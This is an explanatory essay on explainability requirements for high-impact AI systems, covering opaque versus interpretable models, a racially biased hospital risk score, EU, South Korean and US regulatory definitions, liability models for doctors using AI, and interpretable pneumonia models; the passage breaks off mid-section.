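# Explainability requirements for high-impact AI systems, and when unexplainable systems can be justified

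## What makes an AI system unexplainable

Explainability is the ability to state, in terms the recipient understands, how and why an AI system produces its outputs. Calls for explainability focus on high-impact systems, whose outputs can seriously affect a person's health, safety, rights or access to essential services. Many of the most accurate high-impact systems are black boxes, which means people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Regulators, clinicians and philosophers disagree about whether a hospital or public agency may rely on a black box for serious decisions, and on what terms.

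US health systems, for example, use risk scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score at a large academic hospital. The software takes a year of a patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs) and returns a number. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualify for enrolment. Those above the 55th are referred to their primary care doctor, who looks at some background data and considers whether the programme would help. Industry estimates suggest that health systems apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

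A patient whom the programme never contacts would want to know what in her record kept her out, and whether the record is right. Her doctor would want to know whether the score reflects anything he doesn't already know about her. The developer needs to know why the score is sometimes wrong, and the regulator needs evidence about the patients as a whole. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which reports on a March 2025 workshop run by the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, divides the needs in much the same way. The delegates, who were giving expert opinions rather than setting official policy, added that too much explanation may overload readers and make them lose confidence, while too little can lead to blind trust.

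### How a model becomes opaque

A training program, rather than a person, sets the rules of a machine-learned score. Developers first collect past records for which they already know the answer, such as each patient's claims from one year paired with their medical costs the next year. The model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, set to more or less arbitrary values. The training program runs the records through the formula, compares its predictions with the real figures, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the errors stop falling. The final formula differs from the first only in its weights, and nobody has written down a reason for any of them.

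If the formula is short, that hardly matters, because a person can read it. Suppose training ended with this (the numbers are invented):

> predicted cost = $1,000 + $2,500 × emergency visits + $900 × regular medications + 0.4 × last year's cost

The formula predicts $10,700 for a patient with two emergency visits, three medications and $5,000 of costs last year. Anyone who has the formula can see that each emergency visit adds $2,500 to any patient's prediction.

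A neural network arranges sums like this one in layers. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of all the inputs and, in a common design, passes the result on only if it is above zero. The units in the next layer do the same with the first layer's results, and so on until a final sum gives the prediction. A network with 1,000 inputs and three layers of 1,000 units has about three million weights, and is small by current standards.

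Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives two reasons why such a system is opaque. It performs too many operations for a person to survey, and the operations are "sub-symbolic", so each one is hard to interpret. For example, a unit in the second layer might hold the value 0.37 for some patient. That number combines a thousand other values, each itself computed from her claims, and it usually doesn't correspond to a named concept like "diabetes" or "recent surgery". Both properties are needed to make the system opaque. A person could check a sample of the operations if they were meaningful, as an auditor does with invoices, or work out by trial what each one contributes if there were only a few.

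Like everyone else, the developers of an unexplainable neural network don't know why it gives one output rather than another. They can print every weight and replay every multiplication, but they know only in general terms what the network does, so they can rarely foresee its mistakes by inspecting it. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Developers generally discover such errors through extensive testing.

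The usual justification for using an opaque model is accuracy, though it is unclear how much accuracy opacity adds. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, holds that simplifying a model typically makes its predictions worse, since black boxes often do better by capturing complicated patterns. The MHRA report, drawing on the agency's earlier work, calls this trade-off a myth. Buijsman cites four empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy. The loss of accuracy from using an explainable model probably varies a good deal from task to task, in which case a developer who cites it to justify an opaque one ought to have measured it.

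### Secrecy and lack of training

A patient would find the four-term formula above just as opaque if its vendor refused to publish it. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that algorithms used at large scale are typically proprietary, so independent researchers have to test them from outside and guess at what causes any disparity they find. Their own study was unusual because they had the score's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it was built to predict.

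A system can also be opaque because the reader lacks the expertise to understand it. A statistician can understand a table of coefficients at a glance, but most patients and many doctors can't. Some delegates at the MHRA workshop thought a little knowledge could be worse than none, since it can make users overconfident.

Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or a competent intermediary deals with lack of training, but these do little about complexity. Even if the developer published the three million weights and every reader were trained in statistics, the developer still could not explain why one patient scored higher than another. When a vendor states that nobody can explain its system, it is therefore worth finding out whether the system is too complex to explain or the vendor is unwilling to explain it.

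### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, justification

Transparency is openness about a system's existence, purpose, data, testing and limits, and it is possible even for a black box. Transparency of this kind would disclose the most important fact about the risk score, which is that it predicts a patient's medical costs rather than how ill she is. At the same level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year, so at the 97th percentile of the score they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. When the researchers simulated a score without this gap in health, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They could show these disparities from the scores, the prediction target and the patients' health records, without tracing how the system calculated any one patient's score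 from her claims.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how each input changes the output. The invented formula is interpretable, and would remain so even if the vendor kept it secret, so a model can be interpretable without being transparent.

Explainability depends on who receives the explanation. The standard BS/AAMI 34971, which the MHRA report cites, defines it as a system's property of presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way humans can understand. A formula with a readable weight for each of 5,000 billing codes is interpretable to an analyst, but it explains nothing to a patient until someone translates it. Separate techniques can also generate explanations, with varying success, for a model that nobody can read.

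Sources use "interpretability" and "explainability" in different ways. In the MHRA report, "interpretability" concerns how a model works, and "explainability" concerns why it gave a particular output. Schnurr argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally meet the EU requirement that users be able to interpret outputs. On that reading, a deployer (the hospital, insurer or agency that uses the system) could "interpret" the output of a model whose workings remain opaque.

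A justification gives reasons why a decision, or the use of a system, is acceptable, whether or not anyone understands the system's inner workings. Buijsman distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns whether one is entitled to believe an output, from normative justification, which concerns whether one may use the system. The risk score had a good deal of epistemic justification. Among the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the score was about equally sound as a forecast of spending for both groups. The mistake was using that forecast to ration care. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer's choice was not foolish, since the programme existed partly to save money and the whole industry predicted costs. But no explanation would have fixed the problem, because "Your score is low because your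 claims were low last year" may be true and clear, yet it gives a sick patient no reason to accept being left out.

A system might also be justified even when it can't be explained. The same researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. A hospital could cite those results to defend the second model without being able to say how the model arrived at any one patient's score. People disagree about whether such a defence is enough.

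### One case or the whole model

A local explanation covers why the model produced a single output, such as one patient's score. A global explanation covers how the model behaves across all its predictions, so a deployer can give it before any particular decision. The MHRA workshop matched global explanations to regulators and policymakers, and local ones to clinicians and other end users.

The distinction between global and local explanations barely matters for the short formula, because putting a patient's figures into the global explanation gives the local one. In this patient's case, $5,000 of her predicted $10,700 comes from emergency visits. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so a further emergency visit might raise one patient's prediction by $4,000 and leave another's unchanged. A correct local explanation for the first patient is then a poor guide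 to the second, and a global summary that averages over both may not describe either accurately.

Some faults appear only at the global level. The risk score did not use race as an input, so a list of the inputs behind a single patient's score could not have included it. Even if every such list had been accurate, the racial pattern would have stayed hidden until someone compared thousands of patients.

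### What counts as high-impact

Official definitions of "high-impact" depend on a system's consequences, not on how hard its model is to understand. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that have the potential to significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in listed areas, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). These areas include health care services, medical devices, drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan assessments, and student assessment, and the government can add others by decree. Under the ministry's guidelines, this definition is applied in two steps, according to *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series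 (3)* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. The first is to check whether the system operates in a listed area, and the second is to judge how serious the impact or risk is, given the rights at stake and how much the system increases the danger to them.

EU law has its own legal category of "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it covers uses that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as robot-assisted surgery, CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Schnurr traces the classification to two sources, existing product safety legislation and a predefined list of risk domains. A hospital risk score could conceivably qualify under either, as a medical device or as a tool that controls access to an essential service. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules begin to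 apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The US definition of high-impact AI covers only AI that federal agencies use. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI used for patient risk assessment or for allocating care under public insurance is high-impact, though an agency can document why a particular use falls outside the definition. No system is too simple to count as AI under the memo, so the four-term formula could qualify if training had produced it. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

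The scope of "principal basis" is already disputed. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance that the federal personnel office issued in August 2026. The office holds that an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the "decisional logic" and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can heavily influence an outcome without counting as a principal basis.

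The hospital's figures partly support his worry. Doctors there had a say over every patient between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and 19.2 percent of the people in the programme were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each score band, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

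## Why funders and health regulators ask for explainability

A research funder reviews a proposal for an AI system before anyone has built it, so it can only check what the applicants plan to explain. A health regulator usually sees a finished product and has to decide whether doctors can use it safely. Both ask for explainability for much the same reasons, though addressing some of them requires something other than an explanation of the model.

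### What the European Union asks of research proposals

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, puts proposals through an ethics review that has a section on AI. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) says a good proposal should describe, whenever relevant, how users will be able to get an explanation of the system's decisions. Where possible, the explanation should include the reasons for a particular decision. In every case, the system or the people deploying it should be able to state what the decision was and which data it used.

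That minimum is low enough that the hospital risk score would meet it with a printout that gives the patient's percentile, the 60th, and lists the inputs the software used, which were her age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. A black box can produce this printout as easily as a short formula can, because the printout doesn't show how any of the inputs affected the score.

Dainow and Brey ask for more explainability when a decision affects an individual. They want software that approves personal loans to give a readable explanation of every decision. They see less need for transparency in a system that manages appointments, because it might have only a limited impact on people's lives. That depends on what the appointments are for. By their own test, software that decides who waits three months for a cancer scan is closer to the loan system. They are also a little inconsistent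 about how firm the requirement is, using a capitalised "MUST" for giving affected people comprehensible information about the logic involved but only "should" for explaining how the system reaches decisions.

All of this is expert advice that the two men drafted at the European Commission's request. It isn't official EU guidance, and applicants can take another approach. The Commission's shorter self-assessment guide has more force. Every ethics report on a Horizon Europe project tells the grant holders to follow it, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), and a project can lose its grant for severe breaches of the ethics rules. An early version, EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), asks applicants how they will inform users about the way the system takes decisions "and the logic behind them (if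 relevant)", and says users should get this explanation "whenever possible".

The demand seems to have changed little since then. The Ljubljana guide, written in April 2026 for the university's own researchers, recommends the ethics-by-design approach and adds no explainability requirement. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a set of slides for a March meeting, still refers applicants to the July 2021 version of the self-assessment guide. *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), a guide for the related funding programme Eurostars, is more direct. It states that AI systems should be able to provide a "suitable explanation" of their decision-making whenever they can have a significant impact on people's lives. "Suitable" could mean a printout of the inputs or a full account of the reasons, and the printout is far easier to get from a neural network.

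Funders have also paid for the development of explainability techniques. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021, which made the abbreviation "XAI" common. It aimed to develop models that stayed accurate while helping users understand them well enough to know when to rely on them. In the European advice, Dainow and Brey suggest XAI tools to developers as one way of making a system explainable.

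### Errors, bias and oversight

Delegates at the MHRA workshop argued that explanations let people find errors and biases before these harm patients. They added that a regulator with no insight into how an algorithm works will struggle to predict its failures.

For bias against a group, such as the racial gap in the hospital risk score, testing works better than explanations of single scores, but it covers only the cases that somebody thought to test. Suppose a model has learned to treat the brand of a scanner as a sign of disease. It might pass every test at the hospital that supplied its training data and then fail at the next one. An explanation showing that the scanner's label drove the predictions would reveal the problem in advance. It would also help developers fix the model, since a failed test seldom shows what is wrong. This is a good reason for developers and regulators to want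 explanations, but a weaker reason to give one to every patient.

Dainow and Brey define human oversight as people's ability to understand, supervise and control a system. Supervision and control do not always require an explanation. A doctor can overrule a sepsis alarm without knowing how it works, and a hospital can switch the alarm off if its monthly figures show too many missed cases. Oversight also depends on whether the person or the software works first. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) cites radiology research which found that doctors' judgement stayed more independent when the AI read the scan second than when it read first or filtered out scans it classified as normal. A hospital can have the AI read second even if nobody can explain how it works.

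It is harder to know which outputs to overrule. A doctor who disagrees with the alarm knows only that either she or the alarm is wrong, and some delegates at the MHRA workshop noted that clinicians may begin to doubt their own judgement when they override an AI. If an explanation showed that the alarm rested on a mistyped temperature, the doctor would have a reason to ignore it. This part of oversight therefore needs some explanation of the individual output, provided that explanations help doctors catch mistakes, which experiments have to test.

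### Accountability and liability

Dainow and Brey hold that developers can't answer for a system unless they can explain how and why it behaves as it does. But much of what an investigator would ask concerns what people did, such as who chose medical costs as the thing to predict, which tests they ran, and who approved the result. Investigators can answer these questions from good records, even when the system is a black box. Dainow and Brey also ask developers to document their design decisions, log the system's outputs and allow independent audits.

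Liability is more difficult, because a court has to decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Wei and colleagues compare two hypothetical diagnostic systems: an "Oracle" that gives its conclusion without explanation, and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its conclusion as precisely as another doctor would. Their comparison is a legal argument with a small game-theory model, not an experiment.

A doctor isn't liable if she agrees with the Oracle when it is right or overrules it when it is wrong. If she agrees with it when it is wrong, she can argue that she wasn't careless, since the machine reached the same conclusion, or that a defective machine misled her. She then shares the liability with the manufacturer or escapes it altogether. If she overrules the Oracle when it is right, she alone is liable.

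Let *p* be the probability that the Oracle is right, *L* the full liability and *S* the doctor's share when she and the Oracle are both wrong. With losses written as positive numbers, the model comes to this:

> expected loss if she agrees = (1 − p) × S
>
> expected loss if she disagrees = p × L

Agreeing is cheaper when *p* is greater than S / (S + L). If the courts split liability evenly, *S* is half of *L*, so it is cheaper for her to agree with any Oracle that is right more than a third of the time. Even if she bore the full liability for a shared mistake, the threshold would rise only to one half.

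Wei and colleagues use the system's overall accuracy for *p*, but the same arithmetic works with a doctor's estimate for a single case. Suppose the full liability is $300,000 and, after examining the patient, the doctor thinks the Oracle's diagnosis has a 40 percent chance of being right. Her expected cost is 0.6 × $150,000 = $90,000 if she agrees and 0.4 × $300,000 = $120,000 if she disagrees, so on average she saves money by signing a diagnosis she thinks is probably wrong. Wei and colleagues regard this as a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose tests or treatments to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient.

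With an AI Colleague the doctor loses her excuse. She could have checked the reasoning, so she bears the full liability whenever her final decision is wrong. She can either agree every time or assess each case for herself, and assessing pays only if she is good enough at it. The model gives her chance of catching an error as *k* × *p* × *E*. Here *k* is her diligence as a fraction of a perfectly diligent doctor's, and *E* is how explainable the system is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her chance of wrongly rejecting a correct answer is (1 − *k*) × (1 − *p* × *E*). She does better to assess each case when *k* exceeds this threshold:

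> k′ = (1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE]

The threshold is 0.5 for a system that is fully explainable and right 70 percent of the time. The threshold rises to about 0.81 if the system is only half as explainable, so all but the most diligent doctors would be safer agreeing with the system every time.

This result depends partly on the formulas' assumption that explanations make doctors better at spotting errors. If explanations mostly persuade doctors that the system is right, doctors will carry all the liability and catch no more mistakes than before. The argument about the Oracle needs only the weaker assumption that courts are more lenient with a doctor who agreed with the machine. Legislators could remove that leniency without requiring explanations, by making the doctor fully liable for shared mistakes, but they would then be punishing her for errors she had no way to detect. The best argument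 for explainability here is probably that it makes it fair to hold the doctor responsible.

Wei and colleagues argue that explainability also helps the manufacturer. Once a system is accurate enough to be certified, its manufacturer benefits more from explainability than from further accuracy, they argue, because explainability shifts responsibility to the doctor. The manufacturer would still be liable if the explanation did not match what the system had done and misled a careful doctor. But injured patients may pursue whoever is easiest to sue, and Wei and colleagues expect them to turn to the doctor or the hospital rather than the manufacturer. They cite a study that counted only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016.

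### Contesting decisions and building trust

Dainow and Brey also argue that people can't contest an output without meaningful information about the system's purpose, inputs and operations. How much information a patient needs depends on her objection. Disclosing the input data is enough if she thinks her record is wrong, and disclosing what the score predicts is enough if she thinks the hospital shouldn't ration nurses by predicted cost.

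To challenge a decision based on a model's score, a patient needs reasons specific to her case, which the law sometimes entitles her to. Suspecting that the model gave far too much weight to one missed appointment is not enough, and a list of a thousand inputs helps little if she doesn't know which ones are worth checking. A hospital might instead offer, for example, a fresh decision by a doctor who hasn't seen the score. That would correct some bad outcomes, but the patient still wouldn't learn whether the first decision was a mistake.

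Trust is the most readily cited reason in health care. Delegates at the MHRA workshop thought trust was more likely to develop when clinicians, patients, developers and regulators could all understand how a system reaches its conclusions. The agency also notes that clinicians in intensive care and emergency departments report low confidence in recommendations from opaque systems, which can leave them unable to make life-critical decisions.

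Trust is a weaker argument for explainability than the others, though, because a persuasive explanation can raise trust in a bad system as well as a good one. A hospital should want its doctors to trust a system when it is likely to be right, and the system's results on similar patients are more direct evidence of that than an explanation is. Academics at the workshop observed that some users are content to adopt an AI system on its performance alone. Another suggestion at the workshop was that patients may need less explanation as systems mature. If so, part of the demand for explanations comes from the lack of a track record, and good results over several years might satisfy it.

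### OncoFlow and the MHRA's doubts about explanation methods

The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the MHRA uses real products to work through regulatory problems. One of the products was OncoFlow, which helps cancer teams choose treatments. Its first model extracts facts from the patient's information, and its second matches them to treatments. The system combines large language models with rule-based techniques and draws on national guidelines, clinical trials, drug lists and data on past cancer treatment. The team receives a summary and some treatment options, with charts and a series of steps that show how the system reached each recommendation.

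Delegates used OncoFlow to discuss three kinds of explanation. One was the explainability statement, which describes in plain language how the system makes decisions. Delegates thought current statements often give too little detail about how users will interpret the information, and suggested that the MHRA might endorse a standard template.

"Model reasoning" sets out the steps from a patient's data to the recommendation, rather like a flowchart. Reviewing these steps can take a long time at first, though delegates expected it to become easier as teams got used to the tool. They wanted the display to show which data sources were missing. A system that uses only the health record may have no information about a patient's home life or preferences, which her doctor has learned by talking to her. One proposal was to let patients keep a diary that the cancer team could consult alongside the AI's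 suggestions.

The delegates were more sceptical of quantitative methods, which use numbers and charts to show which inputs most influenced the output. They pointed out that popular techniques such as SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own, which also need explaining. The factors that matter statistically may also differ from those a clinician would consider. Some delegates saw value in running several methods and checking whether the results match.

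The step-by-step display seems the most useful of these to a doctor because she can check the steps against other sources. For example, OncoFlow might recommend a drug because the patient's tumour has a certain mutation and a national guideline recommends the drug for that mutation. The doctor can look for the mutation in the record and the drug in the guideline, without knowing how a language model found the mutation in forty pages of notes. For many high-impact systems, there is no such guideline. A model that predicts sepsis from a thousand readings may have found a pattern that no textbook describes, so a list of steps would give the doctor little to look up.

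Earlier work by the MHRA raised three problems with explanation methods. First, they often don't show how a model works, but add a layer of interpretation on top of it, which can make a decision more convoluted and increase the risk of human error. Second, many explanations are too unclear or lack the detail people need to understand the decision. Third, people believe that explainability reduces accuracy, which the agency considers a myth. If the agency is right, a developer should try a simpler model before looking for ways to explain a complicated one.

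### The American test of independent review

Under US law, whether clinical software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that supports clinical decisions from the device rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. Its purpose must be to support or advise a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

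The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. For the last condition, it recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also explain in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to develop it and how they validated it. The software should alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unusual. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, since a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. The revision is looser in one respect, because the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software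 otherwise meets the conditions.

Most of the items on the FDA's list are disclosures that a developer could make for a neural network, but it is less clear that they would satisfy the wording of the statute. A doctor may know that a model was trained on data from 50,000 patients and was right 85 percent of the time in trials, but that gives her little to review when judging whether it is right about a particular patient. A system like OncoFlow, which can cite a guideline for its advice, more clearly meets the condition.

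A black-box system whose advice clinicians cannot check can still reach patients, but it generally counts as a medical device, so the FDA can first demand evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, the law accepts a clinician's ability to check the advice as a substitute for regulatory review of the product.

### The rise and fall of the US model card

For about two years, another US agency required disclosure about predictive tools in electronic health records, whether or not the FDA regulated them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health record software, revised its criteria for "decision support interventions" in a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to offer users 31 "source attributes" about it, which became known as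 its model card.

According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the developer had to describe on the card the tool's unsuitable uses, its input features, and how well its data represented different groups of people. The card also had to cover steps taken to reduce bias, external validation, performance measures, and the maintenance and update schedule. Developers had a separate duty to manage the tool's risks. The card provides transparency rather than explainability, because it doesn't explain any individual patient's score. But a hospital can learn from it whether the tool has been tested on patients like its own, which is much of what the hospital needs to know before buying.

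In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began, HHS, which runs the programme, proposed to remove it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5. The proposal would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency justified dropping the model cards by citing their lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish for less regulation of AI.

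Opponents replied that the cards were useful. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to nutrition labels and argued that details such as whose data a tool was trained on can reveal its potential for biased or incorrect conclusions. Mondaq's legal commentary *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* described the requirements as narrow but some of the only federal transparency guardrails for health care AI.

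The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. The agency had scaled back its proposal considerably (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), cutting 14 criteria instead of 34 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removed the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, was still evaluating the rule but expected several of the changes to help both developers and health care providers. Most of the changes take effect 60 days after publication, at the end of December (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

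The agency defended the removal partly by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule. The agency also held that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety.

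That objection is strong, because the agency had once made the same point. According to Hooper Lundy, when the agency introduced the attributes, it expected them to help organisations "during procurement, implementation, and analysis" as well as individual users. Low readership at the bedside is evidence only against the benefit to individual users. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed to end it, which left little time to demonstrate any clinical utility.

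The appeal to the FDA also leaves a gap, because software that passes the independent-review test and meets the other three conditions never goes through device review. Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for such tools. Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, though a small rural hospital will probably find it harder to insist on them than a large chain will.

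## Explaining before a decision and explaining after it

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each pneumonia patient's risk of dying, and admits those at highest risk. Before a patient arrives, the hospital can say which measurements the model uses and how they generally affect the estimate. It can tell her that her own temperature and blood pressure raised her risk to 20 percent only after the model has assessed her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) make this distinction in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a paper on European data protection law. They argue that an explanation given before a decision can logically cover only how the system works in general, because nobody can know the reasons for a decision before it is made. An explanation given afterwards can also cover the particular case.

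People often confuse when an explanation is given with how it is produced. Anyone who has an interpretable model can read the explanation off the model itself. For a black box, developers usually need a post hoc method, a separate technique that produces explanations of a finished model's outputs. "Post hoc" means "after this", which adds to the confusion, but "this" refers to the model's training, so a developer can run the method before the model scores any patients at the hospital.

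The two distinctions give four combinations, which the table illustrates with two models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, a pneumonia model built from patient records. The second is an imagined black box that does the same job.

| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable model** | The hospital publishes the model's curve for age, which climbs steeply from 66 | The doctor reads off the curve that being 86 added 0.35 to this patient's risk score |
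| **Black box with a post hoc method** | The developer estimates, from past patients, how much age matters on average | The developer estimates how much age contributed to this patient's score |

The explanations in the top row are exact because they show the model's own arithmetic. Those in the bottom row are estimates of how the model works, and they can be inaccurate even when the model's prediction for the patient is correct.

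### Whether a general account settles the individual case

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, object that the timing distinction does not hold. A trained model is generally deterministic, so it applies the same rules to every case and always gives the same output for the same inputs. Anyone with a complete account of the model and a patient's data could therefore work out her result, and the reasons for it, in advance. The patient could do this herself, since she has her own data or can ask for it. Wachter and colleagues partly agree, writing that when developers fully disclose a simple or linear model, one can in principle predict the reasons for a specific decision.

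A second model by Caruana and colleagues is a good test of the objection because it is interpretable but enormous. It predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It takes 3,956 inputs, including lab results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays, and adds up 4,456 terms. A person can read any one term as a graph, but nobody could read them all and see what they imply for a particular patient. Once the patient's data are available, a computer can look up her position on every graph and sort the terms by how much each adds to her risk. The researchers found that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to any one patient.

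One patient had a 93 percent predicted chance of readmission. The four largest contributions to the patient's risk score came from the number of inpatient stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. The next two came from large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. Together these six terms added about 1.5 to the score. But going from an average risk to 93 percent takes a rise of almost 5, so the list looks sensible but leaves out more than two thirds of the increase.

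Selbst and Powles are right that the general rules determine the individual result. They also doubt that a specific decision is harder to explain than a whole system, and here the decision is clearly easier to explain. But people can calculate a result without understanding it, as developers of neural networks find. Selbst and Powles accept that many machine-learned systems can't currently be explained in either way, so they claim only that if people can explain the system, they can explain the case.

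The patient's data also have to exist. Some of the readmission model's inputs come from tests done during her stay, so nobody could work out her score on the day she was admitted. Selbst and Powles point out, however, that a system can process the data and produce reasons before anyone issues a decision. Reasons are probably most useful to a doctor then, because she can still decide whether to follow the score.

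### How to read an interpretable model

The simplest interpretable models in medicine are points-based scores. One of them, CURB-65, helps doctors judge the severity of pneumonia. It gives one point each for confusion, blood urea above 7 millimoles per litre, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A confused 70-year-old who takes 32 breaths a minute scores 3, which suggests hospital treatment, while patients who score 0 or 1 can often be treated at home. Anyone can check the sum and see that she would score 2 if her breathing slowed to 24. The drawback of this simplicity is that the score adds a full point for age at 65 and treats a 65-year-old the same as a 90-year-old.

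Doctors have written hundreds of such scores by hand, according to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, develops programs that choose the items and points from data. They search for the score that minimises this quantity:

> prediction error + λ × number of items

The number λ is the penalty for each item added to the score. If λ is 0.01 and the error is the share of cases the score gets wrong, the program adds an item only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best whole-number points is computationally hard, though recent algorithms can do it within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a score by adding, removing and rounding items himself.

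A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

> g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In the pneumonia model, *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, so E[*y*] is her probability of dying, *p*. The function *g* converts that probability to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the scale of the risk score. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and each curve *f* shows how much one input adds to or subtracts from the score. Training can give the curves almost any shape, but the model can only add up their values.

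Caruana and colleagues also allowed a few terms that combine two inputs, which a person can read as a heat map. Their pneumonia model has 46 inputs and ten such pairs, or 56 terms in all. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352.

The curve for age is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, passing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, where it roughly levels off. These values are added to a baseline of −2.2, the log-odds of the average risk of about 10 percent. If every other term is zero, a 40-year-old scores −2.47, a 7.8 percent risk of dying, and an 86-year-old scores −1.85, a 13.6 percent risk. Age matters less than a very high fever, since a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the score, which multiplies the odds of dying by at least 2.7.

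People can question the details of the curve, which is part of its value. Risk jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or health insurance. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently, though this jump could be an artefact. The apparent fall after 100 is probably an error caused by having so few patients that old. The curve for heart rate looked so odd that the researchers went back to the records, where they found no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently the staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

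### How asthma came to lower the risk of death

The same model predicts that a pneumonia patient with a history of asthma is less likely to die than one without. Caruana and other researchers had seen this pattern in the mid-1990s, while working on a large project that tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients hospitals should admit and which they should treat at home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

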